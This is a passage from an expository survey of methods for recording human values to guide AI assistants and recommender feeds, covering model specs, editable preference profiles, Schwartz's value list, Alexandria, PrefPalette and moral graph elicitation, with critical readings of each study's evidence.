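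A developer could test whether written reasons help by training one copy of a model on examples alone and another on the same examples with reasons attached. The developer would then give both copies the teacher's request as well as requests from students, because replies to students alone would not reveal the difference. If the second copy writes the answer key more often and still withholds answers from students, the reasons added something the examples lacked.

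OpenAI has evidence that people and models can read its Model Spec in more than one way. It lists ambiguities, where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behaviour, among the recurring problems that prompt revisions, but doesn't report how common they are. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the document, designed to cover as many of its assertions as possible with a small number of scenarios. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, a small part of which comes from judging older models by newer policies.

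A compliance score doesn't directly measure ambiguity. A model can fail a scenario because it read the rule differently, because training didn't teach it the rule, or because the grader misread the rule. It can also pass because it and the grader share a reading that the rule's writers didn't intend. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report both how well their models follow their specs and what they do to ensure it. Those reports would be more informative if they listed disagreements between graders separately.

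### Plain-language controls for a feed

Text can also record what one person wants. In *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024) asked 24 regular users of Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok or Twitter to think aloud as they judged posts in their own feeds. The researchers broke each judgement into a feature of the post, such as a hashtag, and a statement of why that feature mattered, for example that the hashtag belongs to a fashion trend the user has been following.

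Many of these judgements were too nuanced to capture with likes or viewing time. Many participants also wanted feeds built around people they cared about instead of recommended content. A user can easily state this preference in a sentence, including exceptions such as "show me my sister's posts even if they're dull".

Researchers have built recommenders that take instructions through chat, and others that let users edit a written description of their tastes. These controls have the same problems as older ones. Feng and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that users may not know a control exists, find it tedious to keep up to date, or see no point in using it. Most users prefer a system that combines explicit instructions with what it learns from their behaviour.

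A platform that combines the two has to choose how much weight to give the instruction, as it does for survey answers. If the weight is too small, the user may reasonably conclude that the control does nothing.

A user who asks for fewer arguments in her feed may not notice if the instruction has no effect. Feng and colleagues cite studies in which people were more satisfied when they had controls, even ones that didn't affect the output. A platform therefore can't show that a plain-language control works by asking whether users like it. It has to compare feeds with and without the instruction and check whether arguments are less common with it.

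### Profiles that people can edit

A system can infer a user's profile from their choices, put it into words and let them correct it, so users don't have to write their own. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) developed a way to do this in *From Weights to Words* and tested it in two preregistered experiments.

A choice between two films doesn't reveal which of their many differences mattered, but people rule out most explanations without thinking. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, nobody supposes it was because Brown comes first in the alphabet. A standard preference model has no such common sense, but language models can usually produce sensible explanations in words. The method uses those explanations to limit what the preference model can learn:

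1. It samples 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair, which makes about 1,000 reasons in all.
3. The language model groups the reasons into themes and turns these into a short list of named dimensions, such as "humour intensity" for films or "privacy" for moral dilemmas. Each dimension has a description of its low and high ends.
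4. The language model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model converts the comparisons into scores.
5. The method represents every option as a vector of 4,096 numbers and finds the direction in that space that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

With ten dimensions, the system needs to learn only ten weights for each person. It uses them in a weighted sum like that of Barreto and colleagues, where the weight *θ*ₖ is how much the person cares about dimension *k*.

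After each choice, the system can show the person what it infers. Someone who picks a comedy set in space might see "You love humor intensity" and a similar statement about science-fiction worldbuilding. If she chose the film for its jokes, she can remove the second statement. In another version of the interface, she can move each statement along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system averages her responses for each dimension, rescales them, and uses the result *m*ₖ as a starting estimate of her weight. It then chooses the weights that minimise

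−Σ log P(her observed choices) + (*λ*/2) Σ *θ*ₖ² + (*μ*/2) Σ (*θ*ₖ − *m*ₖ)²

The first term rewards weights that explain her choices, the second discourages large weights, and the third keeps the weights near what she said. With a larger *μ*, the system relies more on her edits.

The moral dilemma experiment had 450 participants and the film experiment had 449. Each experiment split them into three groups of about 150, and every participant made 20 choices. One group only made choices, the second could also keep or remove the system's statements, and the third could also adjust them on the five-step scale. The researchers measured accuracy by fitting a person's weights to all but one of her choices and predicting the one left out.

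For the group that only made choices, the researchers compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions. For the other groups, they compared the named dimensions with and without the edits. The table gives the gains in percentage points. "Tuned" means the researchers chose settings such as *μ* using other participants' data, and "live" means the settings that ran during the experiment.

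| What was added | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions in place of random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Keeping or removing statements | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 (n.s.) | +0.1 (n.s.) |
| Adjusting statements on five steps | +2.3 | +1.1 (n.s.) | +2.6 | +0.5 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

The named dimensions clearly beat the random ones, but random directions are a weak baseline. A harder comparison used the ten directions along which the options vary most, which a standard method, principal components analysis, can find without a language model. The named dimensions did better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films. On films, using readable names did not reduce accuracy, but any good summary of the same size might have produced a similar gain. The researchers did not compare the named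 dimensions with a model that uses all 4,096 numbers.

The evidence for the edits is weaker. Three of the four gains are significant with tuned settings, but only one is with the live settings. Tuning on other people's data fairly estimates what a well-adjusted system could do, but a developer would have to repeat the tuning for each new subject, and Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people. The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, so they would be most useful for new users. Editing also takes effort, since each participant reviewed up to 60 statements over 20 choices.

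It isn't clear why removing statements failed to help on films. The system treats a removed statement as indifference, so someone who hates action films can't express her dislike by removing "You love action intensity". The five-step scale would let her express it, and the scale did help on films. But on dilemmas, removal helped more than the scale did, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Participants liked the edited profiles even when the edits didn't improve predictions. Those who kept or removed statements about films preferred the edited profile by an average of 1.07 on a six-point preference scale. They also rated its predictions as more accurate, although it predicted their choices no better overall. People may like a profile simply because it repeats what they have just said. This result and users' satisfaction with controls that did nothing are good reasons to test a profile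 on new choices before trusting users' approval of it.

Edelman and colleagues warn that a system can treat its own suggestions as proof of what users value. The warning is relevant here because the system proposes every statement and selects its strength, and the user only has to agree. Some statements are also hard to reject, since few people would want a profile to record that they "downplay" moral integrity, whatever they chose. The accuracy gains on dilemmas suggest that the edits contained real information, but the gains can't show how much of each answer came from the suggestion.

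Assistants may be a harder case than films. Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 dimensions for language-model replies but did not test them on people. These dimensions captured 6% of the variation between replies, compared with about 15% for films and for dilemmas with only ten dimensions. Most concern style or usefulness, such as conciseness, structure and depth, and none is about honesty or learning. If a student chose the explanation over the exam answers because she wanted to understand the material, the profile might record a taste for depth. She could remove that statement but would have no way to add her reason.

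### Choices for the writer

The writer of a principle has to decide how general to make it. Specific rules leave less to interpretation than general principles, so they make behaviour more predictable, but they go out of date sooner. For example, the Model Spec once told models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, and later models learned to do so through training. In August 2026, OpenAI removed outdated guidance written for models that did not yet reason before answering, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

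OpenAI tests a rule by asking whether one reader, given a realistic request, could write a reply that another reader would recognise as clearly inside or outside the rule. "Be fun" fails this test, while "Explain the ideas behind assessed work without giving the answers, because the student needs to learn them" does much better. The reason in the second rule also covers cases the rule doesn't mention, such as a student who wants to check her answers to an old exam after finishing it.

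Choosing who writes the text partly determines whose values count. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI has also made many changes in response to public feedback. Anthropic credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models. A model's help may make the text easier for models to interpret, but its suggestions need the same scrutiny as the statements in an edited profile. Wider consultation includes more of the people the rules affect, but it also produces more slogans. Asking contributors which reply they would want in a particular case, and why, makes slogans easier to recognise.

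To find out whether a sentence has two readings, a developer can write cases near its boundary and ask several people and models to apply it independently. As with the annotators in the review by Smart and colleagues, some of the agreement will be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. If two judges each accept 80 of 100 replies and give the same verdict on 80, when chance alone would produce about 68 matches, kappa is

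(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The developer then has to work out whether the principle is ambiguous or a judge was careless. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model make each comparison twice, with the order of the options reversed, and kept only the consistent verdicts. The same check works for principles. A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the replies is unreliable, but if two judges each stick to their verdicts and still disagree, they probably read the principle differently. Their explanations should show which word is responsible. After rewriting the principle, the developer should rerun all the earlier cases, including those for other principles, because the new wording may have changed how a model applies them.

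## Scoring items and people on named values

Written principles are ambiguous partly because their writers can use any words they like. A developer can limit this freedom by fixing a list of values in advance and describing every item and every person with scores on that list. This takes four steps: choose the list, score each item on each value, estimate how much each value matters to each person, and combine the two sets of numbers. The combination is usually a weighted sum,

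value score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

where each *r* is how strongly the item expresses a value and each *w* is how much the person cares about it. Some personalised reward models use the same kind of sum, but their features have no agreed meaning. With named values, a user can read her weights and object to them.

### A feed ranked by three values

Suppose the list contains benevolence (care for the people one is close to), stimulation (novelty and excitement) and achievement (success through competence), and that the user who joined for her friends has weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 on them.

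| Post | Benevolence | Stimulation | Achievement | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friend's news | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| B: angry post | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| C: tutorial | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.38 |

The friend's news scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.77 and goes to the top, while the angry post drops to the bottom. A platform would probably still want its engagement predictions, because a value score doesn't show whether she finds a post interesting. For example, a stranger's family news could also score 0.9 for benevolence.

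To mix the two, the platform has to put them on similar scales. When a reply counted for ten likes, the engagement scores were 0.50, 1.60 and 0.25. Dividing them by the largest gives 0.31, 1 and 0.16. If the value score has a weight of *m* and engagement has the rest, A overtakes B when

0.31(1 − *m*) + 0.77*m* > (1 − *m*) + 0.15*m*,

which requires *m* to be above about 0.53. But if the platform also divides the value scores by their maximum, the threshold falls to 0.46. An equal mix of values and engagement therefore puts the angry post first under one convention and the friend's news first under the other. A company that announces such a mix has told its users very little about what they will see.

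### Schwartz's ten values

The three values in the example come from a list of ten by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026), a Delft University of Technology master's thesis on book recommendations, describes Schwartz's theory as the most widely accepted and tested model of values in psychology. The theory defines each value by a goal that motivates people.

| Group | Values |
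|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence); power (status, and control over people or resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint of impulses that might harm others or break norms); tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
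| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure) |

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbours, such as power and achievement, serve similar goals, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The circle partly explains how values relate, which Edelman and colleagues found missing from values written as text. But a plain weighted sum doesn't use the circle, so it allows high weights on both stimulation and tradition, even though they are on opposite sides.

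Surveys ask people to rate each value separately. Since some people rate everything highly, researchers subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings, a step known as ipsatisation. Someone who rates three values 6, 5 and 4 then has the same profile as someone who rates them 3, 2 and 1. The profile shows which values a person puts first but not how strongly the person holds any of them.

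The main evidence for the list is that it replicates. Schwartz identified the ten values in samples from 20 countries. Doting reports that later tests found them as distinct regions in nearly all samples, with the same circular order across cultures, languages and religious groups. The number of values is less settled, since a later version of the theory has 19. Rival lists also exist, such as Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations, and some designers doubt that any fixed list is adequate. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes value-sensitive design, a tradition that treats values as open-ended and asks the people affected which ones matter in each setting.

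These positions are partly compatible. Replication across cultures is good evidence that people everywhere recognise the ten values, but much weaker evidence that they judge posts or answers by those values, which do not include humour or accuracy.

### Choosing from a longer list

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, responded to this problem with a much longer list. They collected 145 values from six published frameworks (not including Schwartz's), three from psychology and three from research on social media and recommenders. They kept the 111 values that concerned the content of a post, could be recognised from a single post and didn't depend heavily on individual taste. They then merged values that tended to occur in the same posts, which left 78.

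The filtering removed "control over your recommender" and "diversity of content". People may well care about both, but a single post can't be scored on either. X's ranking has the same limitation, because it also scores posts one at a time.

Alexandria runs as a browser extension for X. It collects about 70 posts from the user's "For You" feed and has a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score each post 0, 1 or 2 on every value the user has selected. The user gives each value a weight between 0.1 and 1, for or against, and the extension sorts the posts by the weighted sum. The whole process takes five to ten seconds. The extension can only reorder posts that X has already picked.

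To check the scores, five people labelled 30 posts for each of 12 values. The model's labels matched theirs on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 68.8% to 100% across values. Its average error on the 0-to-2 scale was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for an individual human. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers compared its scores with a rounded average of all five votes, but compared each human's scores with the average of the other four. Even so, the model seems about as good as one ordinary annotator.

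In interviews with 12 people, 10 preferred the full library to a single framework. In a larger experiment, 44 people used the full library and 213 used one framework each to adjust their own feeds for ten minutes. People with the library used about half of its values. Their average weight on "equality" was 0.07, compared with 0.50 among people whose only framework contained it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with the library replaced equality with narrower values, such as tolerance or compassion. If so, people choosing from a short list may give a value a high weight only because it is the closest one available.

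In 84 answers, people named a value that a single framework lacked. Both coders found a counterpart in the library for 55 of these, though their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49). The library still lacked wealth and values tied to particular identities, such as allyship. Schwartz's power comes closer to wealth because it covers control over resources, so even a library of 78 values can omit something that a list of ten includes. The experiment recorded which values people chose but did not follow them long enough to show whether the new feeds served them better.

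*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* offered users similar controls over Schwartz's values. In its two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted. According to Doting's summary, they could also distinguish these feeds from the engagement-based ones, which favoured self-enhancement. That is better evidence than the near-zero correlation between the two rankings, which a random shuffle would also produce.

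### Inferring values from book reviews

Few people will set dozens of sliders, so researchers have tried to infer values from what people write. Doting did this with about 1.4 million English reviews by 17,673 users of Goodreads, a site for rating and discussing books. The method used a dictionary of 1,080 words, each assigned to exactly one of Schwartz's ten values. For each user, Doting joined all her reviews into one text, counted the words for each value and subtracted the average:

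score for value *v* = frequency of *v*'s words − average frequency over the ten values

The same procedure, applied to the descriptions of the books recommended to her, gave a second profile. Doting then compared the two with Kendall's *τ*, a rank correlation. Ten values form 45 pairs, and *τ* depends on how many of those pairs come in the same order in both profiles. Ignoring ties,

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / 45

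so a *τ* of 0.27 means that about 63% of pairs match, where unrelated rankings would match on 50%.

Doting tested four algorithms with and without the user's value profile as an input. UserKNN recommends books liked by similar users. BPRMF learns vectors for users and books, DeepFM uses a neural network to find combinations of features, and SASRec uses the order in which a user read books. The accuracy measure, NDCG@10, is higher when books that the user later rated 4 or 5 are nearer the top of a list of ten, and its maximum is 1.

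| Algorithm | *τ* without profile | *τ* with profile | Accuracy without and with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 0.269 | 0.327 | 0.0177 → 0.0096 (−46%) |
| BPRMF, first run | 0.269 | 0.352 | 0.0109 → 0.0104 (−5%) |
| BPRMF, equal training | 0.336 | 0.352 | 0.0105 → 0.0104 (−1%) |
| DeepFM | 0.133 | 0.128 | 0.0036 → 0.0020 (−44%) |
| SASRec | 0.289 | 0.327 | 0.0250 → 0.0175 (−30%) |

Doting concludes that standard recommenders are weakly aligned with users' values, with an average *τ* of 0.24, and that adding value profiles generally increases alignment but somewhat reduces accuracy. The BPRMF results are a reason for caution about the second claim. In the first run, the standard version stopped after 20 rounds of training and the version with profiles after 70. When both had 70 rounds, the gain in alignment from profiles shrank from 31% to 5%. The extra training on ordinary reading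 data raised *τ* about four times as much as the profiles did.

The first claim also needs a comparison that Doting doesn't report, between each user and the books recommended to somebody else. DeepFM recommended one children's novel, *Okay for Now*, to about 16,000 of some 17,600 users, so its lists were barely personalized, yet its *τ* was 0.13. Averaging Doting's two clusters of users gives a typical user's ranking of the ten values. This ranking agrees with the average ranking in the recommended books on about 30 of the 45 pairs, for a *τ* of around 0.3. Reviewers and blurb writers both use many words about benevolence and few about tradition. Some of the measured alignment probably comes from this shared pattern, and the missing comparison would show how much.

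### When a word count measures the topic

Dictionary scores can also reflect what a book is about rather than what its reader values. If a reviewer praises a novel for showing how power corrupts, the word "power" raises the reviewer's score for power. The blurb of a similar novel will contain the same word, so the reviewer's profile will match that novel's because they share a topic.

Doting identifies one form of this problem. Reviews often contain book titles, so "I loved *The Power of Now*" counts towards power. Removing title words did not meaningfully change how stable a user's profile was from year to year. But this test cannot detect the broader problem, because someone who reads war novels every year will have a stable profile whatever she thinks of war.

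Other checks of the dictionary gave mixed results. In its original validation, scores correlated moderately with people's survey answers for seven of the ten values, but showed no correspondence for security, conformity or power. When Doting first applied it to poetry reviews, the average correlation between a user's scores in different years was 0.08, compared with 0.32 in the original work. The correlation was similar to the original only among users with at least four reviews a year. The four groups of values separated clearly but in the wrong arrangement, with self-transcendence opposite openness to change. Doting still concludes that the dictionary can be applied to book reviews, which seems a stronger conclusion than these results support.

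The dictionary was also used both to build the profiles that went into the recommenders and to measure success. A higher *τ* therefore shows that a recommender used the profile it received, not that users got books closer to their values. The loss of accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because people may often read books that don't fit their values, or the profiles may have been mostly noise. Researchers can't tell which from past ratings, but they could find out by asking some of the users.

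### What a value means and how much it weighs

Two users might both give benevolence a weight of 0.8 but disagree about whether bluntly criticising a friend's work is benevolent, or they might agree that it is but care about benevolence to different degrees. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call a value's meaning in a particular setting its grounding, and a person's weights over values a value system. Their method learns both groundings and value systems from examples of behaviour.

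It starts with a list of value names for the setting. Each action in each situation then receives several rewards, one per value, in place of a single reward. These rewards are the grounding. An agent's value system is a set of weights that turns them into one total:

*R*(situation, action) = *w*₁*R*₁(situation, action) + *w*₂*R*₂(situation, action) + …

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt two existing techniques to learn the rewards and weights. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best available. Preference-based learning uses comparisons between two courses of action, much as reward modelling does with two answers.

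The separation has practical advantages. If people share a grounding, a system can learn it once from many of them and then needs only a few weights for each new person. A developer who finds a bad recommendation can also ask whether the system misunderstood the value or overestimated its importance. But behaviour alone still can't reveal what people want, so somebody has to add assumptions, and the list of named values is one of them. A weighted sum also lets enough of one value make up for a lack of another, so it can't represent a duty that a person refuses to trade for other values.

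Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, about firefighters, the grounding was especially hard to learn. In the other, about drivers choosing routes on a map inspired by Shanghai, the difficulty was that the values were correlated.

When values are correlated, a person's choices may not reveal how they weight each one. Suppose every route a driver has taken saves time and fuel equally, so that one scores 0.6 on both values and another 0.4 on both. A driver with weights of 0.8 on time and 0.2 on fuel gives the routes totals of 0.6 and 0.4, and so does a driver with the weights reversed. Their choices will be identical, so no amount of data from these routes can show which weights a driver has. If a motorway then opens that scores 0.9 for time and 0.2 for fuel, the first driver values it at 0.76 and takes it, while the second values it at 0.34 and stays on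 the route worth 0.6.

Correlated values also distort a feed even when the weights are known exactly. In Alexandria, someone who likes informative posts might select "wisdom", "knowledgeable people" and "usefulness", and one long explanatory post could score on all three. If each value has a weight of 0.5 and the post gets the top score of 2 on each, it earns 3 points. A post that strongly expresses true friendship, with the full weight of 1, earns only 2. The feed has in effect counted the same preference three times. Kolluri and colleagues reduced this double counting by merging pairs of values with a correlation of at least 0.6. But two values can occur together in posts and still be different, and once they are merged, the user can no longer ask for one without the other.

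### Predicting a community's votes

A developer can break such correlations by creating examples in which only one quality changes. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) did this for 19 attributes: Schwartz's ten values and nine social norms of communication, such as politeness, humour, sarcasm and verbosity. A large language model, Llama 3 405B, rewrote Reddit comments to have more or less of one attribute and otherwise stay the same. For each attribute, a small model then learned from pairs of rewritten comments to recognise which had more of it.

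The next stage predicts which of two comments a Reddit community gave more net upvotes. The model reads the post and the comment, gives each attribute a weight that depends on the text, and adds the weighted attribute information to its representation of the comment. Training withholds this information more and more often, so the trained model can make predictions without the 19 small models. This saves computing time, but anyone who wants to inspect the weights has to run the small models again.

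The table gives average accuracy over 45 communities.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.9% |
| Reward model trained on the text | 80.9% |
| The same, with information about time | 83.7% |
| With time and the nine norms | 84.5% |
| With time and the ten Schwartz values | 84.4% |
| With time and all 19 attributes | 84.9% |

Li and colleagues emphasise a 46.6% relative improvement over GPT-4o, from 57.9% to 84.9% accuracy. GPT-4o had no training on these communities' votes, so the fairer comparison is with the 83.7% achieved without the attributes. The attributes add 1.2 percentage points, less than half the gain from information about time. Schwartz's values add only 0.4 points once the norms are included. On comments from January 2023, after the training period, accuracy fell to 69.3% with the attributes and 68.0% without them.

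The case for the attributes therefore depends mostly on whether people can learn from the weights. Many weights look sensible. Sarcasm has its strongest influence in a community for stories of malicious compliance, and supportiveness in one for people raised by narcissists. But the weights are always positive, so a high weight shows that an attribute influenced the prediction, not whether the community likes it. Verbosity has more influence in AskHistorians than in any other community, but its correlation with votes there was just 0.12. Human annotators also haven't directly validated the attributes, so "benevolence" here is defined by what Llama wrote when asked for more of it.

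AskHistorians also shows how a value missing from the list can affect the weight on one that is included. Li and colleagues connect the weight on verbosity with the community's demand for thorough, well-researched answers, and they acknowledge that factual correctness is not among the 19 attributes. Careful answers tend to be long, so the weight on verbosity may reflect a preference for accuracy. A developer who read it as a preference for length would build an assistant that writes longer answers, which the historians probably wouldn't want.

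### Weights that change with the situation

PrefPalette lets weights vary with context because people seem to judge that way. For example, they value humour more in stand-up comedy than in a news report. PrefPalette's results can't fully separate the effect of context from that of membership, because communities differ in both their members and their topics. Schwartz's theory, by contrast, treats values as stable priorities that hold across situations, and Doting's profiles were fixed for each user. Doting suggests that this may be one reason the profiles didn't help DeepFM, an algorithm designed to use information about context.

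The two views are compatible if a person's priorities stay the same while different values become relevant on different occasions. Suppose the user of the feed usually has weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 for benevolence, stimulation and achievement, but 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 when she is studying for an exam. While studying, she would give the tutorial 0.68 and her friend's news 0.29, the reverse of her usual order. If she spends half her time in each situation and the system stores one average profile, her weights become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, and both posts score exactly 0.53. The system would have no basis for choosing between them, although she has a clear preference at any moment. Separate profiles for each situation would solve this, provided the system could tell which situation she was in.

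## Recording the reasons behind a choice

A record that a user gives benevolence a weight of 0.8 leaves out what she looks for when she tries to be a good friend and why her studies come first this week. She could explain both, but people also explain their choices with slogans, habits and excuses, so a system that records reasons needs a way to decide which to keep. A thick model of value includes rules about what form a value must take, where it must come from, and what makes one value an improvement on another. Edelman and colleagues compare these rules to a grammar, which limits how people can put words together without deciding what they talk about.

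### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule limits what a value can be about. For example, a system might keep only the criteria that someone sees as part of living well and drop those that merely serve another goal, such as acquiring wealth. If a user says she wants to be healthier, the system would ask what matters to her about being healthy. It might then record joy in physical activity instead of a list of blood-test targets.

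Another approach ties values and norms to what people do. Some researchers build agents that watch a group and infer a norm when its members share a behaviour that their own desires don't explain. If even the bored members of an audience applaud, such an agent could conclude that applause is expected.

A rule can also be a test of whether a norm serves its purpose. Contractualists, who hold that people should be able to justify their norms to one another, ask whether everyone affected could accept the norm. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI moderator that bans minority users for reclaiming a slur. The moderator could simulate a bargain among the people involved and find that they wouldn't agree to apply the ban in this case. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of this approach.

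The remaining approach requires a new value to improve on an old one in a way that people can check. For instance, when honesty conflicts with tact, someone might propose respect for the listener as a new value. This is an improvement if it explains when each should come first.

### From an interview to a value card

The most developed example, Moral Graph Elicitation, combines a rule about form with a rule about improvement. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), which introduces the method, starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in choosing, excluding merely instrumental ones. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open, which is an instrumental criterion, and quiet enough for an intimate talk, which reflects something she cherishes.

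They then ask what a person pays attention to when a value guides her choice. They call each answer an attentional policy and define a value as a set of these policies that people often use together and see as part of living well. This makes vague words like "honesty" more specific. The method treats honesty as three different values if one person checks how strong her evidence is, another watches for ways her words could mislead, and a third notices whether what she says feels true to herself.

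A chatbot built on GPT-4 conducts the interview. The participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT and describes what the reply should consider. If she offers a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing it protects. If she can't answer, the chatbot asks her to describe a time when she lived by the value, or to name someone she admires and say what that person would pay attention to. It also checks that her criteria matter to her for their own sake. A separate prompt then turns the conversation into a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of attentional policies. She can ask the chatbot to change the card.

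The system removes duplicates before it shows the participant a card. It searches for existing cards with similar lists, ignoring their titles, and has a language model judge whether any expresses the same value. Two cards match only if people following either would attend to exactly the same things, at roughly the same level of detail. If one matches, the participant sees the existing card and rates how well it represents her.

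### The exam as two cards and a link

For the student who wants answers to a take-home exam, two participants might produce these invented cards:

| | Lifting the load | Growing understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Relieve the student of pressure she can't manage | Help the student become able to do the work herself |
| What to attend to | Signs that she is overwhelmed; tasks that could wait; moments when she relaxes | The idea where she gets stuck; moments when she can explain it in her own words; chances for her to take the next step |

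Neither card could include "answers that will earn marks", because marks are a means to something else. The fear of getting caught could not be included either, although it may be one student's real reason for not cheating.

To link the cards, GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other. It first works out what both values are about, then what the person came to understand and how each item on the old list changed. Here the story might follow a tutor who gave students solutions to ease their anxiety, saw that they were more anxious the next week, and started explaining instead.

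Participants read the story and both cards, and say whether the tutor became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" to mean that once the tutor has learned to choose by the new value, she no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. Coming to care about something else does not count. If enough participants agree that she became wiser, the system draws an arrow from "Lifting the load" to "Growing understanding" and labels it with a context, such as "when a student asks for help with assessed work".

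This record covers cases that a ranking of replies does not. The second card has no condition about whether anyone will check the exam, so an assistant following it should explain the concepts either way. A teacher who asks for an answer key is in a different context, so the link doesn't apply to her.

### How the graph picks a winner

The cards and arrows together form a moral graph. To find the winning value for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. In its usual form, it gives each of *N* cards the score

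score(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ score(*u*)/links(*u*),

where the sum runs over every card *u* with an arrow to *v*, and links(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*. The constant *d* is usually 0.85, and a card with no outgoing arrows shares its contribution equally among all the cards.

Suppose "Growing understanding" has arrows from two cards, "Lifting the load" and "Cheerful encouragement", and has one arrow to "Independent judgement". Counting each incoming arrow as a win puts "Growing understanding" first, by two to one. PageRank gives "Independent judgement" 0.41, "Growing understanding" 0.34 and the other two cards about 0.13 each, because a card receives part of the score of any card that points to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring by following a chain of referrals instead of holding a vote. This method lets a value that few people thought of reach the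 top, but the result can depend on a single arrow. In this example, "Growing understanding" would win without the arrow to "Independent judgement".

A developer can then have people or a language model rate possible replies by how well they follow the winning card, and train an assistant on the ratings. The context can change during a conversation, so a different card may apply if, for example, the student starts to panic.

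### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions. In the first two, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, and a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third is what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% reached a value card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

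About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 75% gained respect for the other participants. People whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as others to feel that their values expressed what they cared about.

For comparison, the researchers ran two 300-person consultations on Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's. One asked for general rules for a chatbot, and the other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the abortion question. The moral graph process scored higher on every relevant question, including trust in the process. But participants may have liked having a chatbot ask about their lives for several minutes, regardless of what it recorded, and no group saw how an assistant would behave if it followed the group's results. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, the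 designers expect satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

The researchers showed participants their own value beside two neighbouring values in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had a fair position. An appendix to the paper changes the meaning of this figure, presenting it as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That is a much stronger claim, since someone can accept a result as fair and still think their own value is better.

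Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that the process ranks the values of people with relevant expertise highly. In the 60 conversations where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22%. As more people's judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The result is promising for PageRank, but it concerns only one value on one question.

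In another test, participants picked the cards that would be wise to apply to their chosen question. They picked cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are too general to give much guidance in any situation. The system had also chosen cards similar to the participant's own value, which would make the two rates more alike.

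### What capabilities can represent

A moral graph records what people attend to, but not what they are able to do after receiving help. Amartya Sen's capability approach, developed as an alternative to measuring well-being by preferences, starts from what people are able to do. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as seeing friends or understanding chemistry. A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings they could achieve. London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) builds on this approach, using a mathematical model of people's functionings, capabilities, freedoms and life plans to define when an AI system really helps someone.

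Suppose that without help, the student can see her friends tonight but can't pass the exam. Given the answers, she can do both. Given an explanation, she can either see her friends or spend the evening studying, which would let her pass and understand the material. Her capability sets are then:

- no help: {friends}
- answers: {friends}, {friends + pass}
- explanation: {friends}, {pass + understanding}

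One simple rule ranks a capability set above another if it contains everything in the other set and something more. By this rule, each kind of help is better than none, but neither is better than the other. Unlike a utility function, the rule can leave options unranked when they offer different goods.

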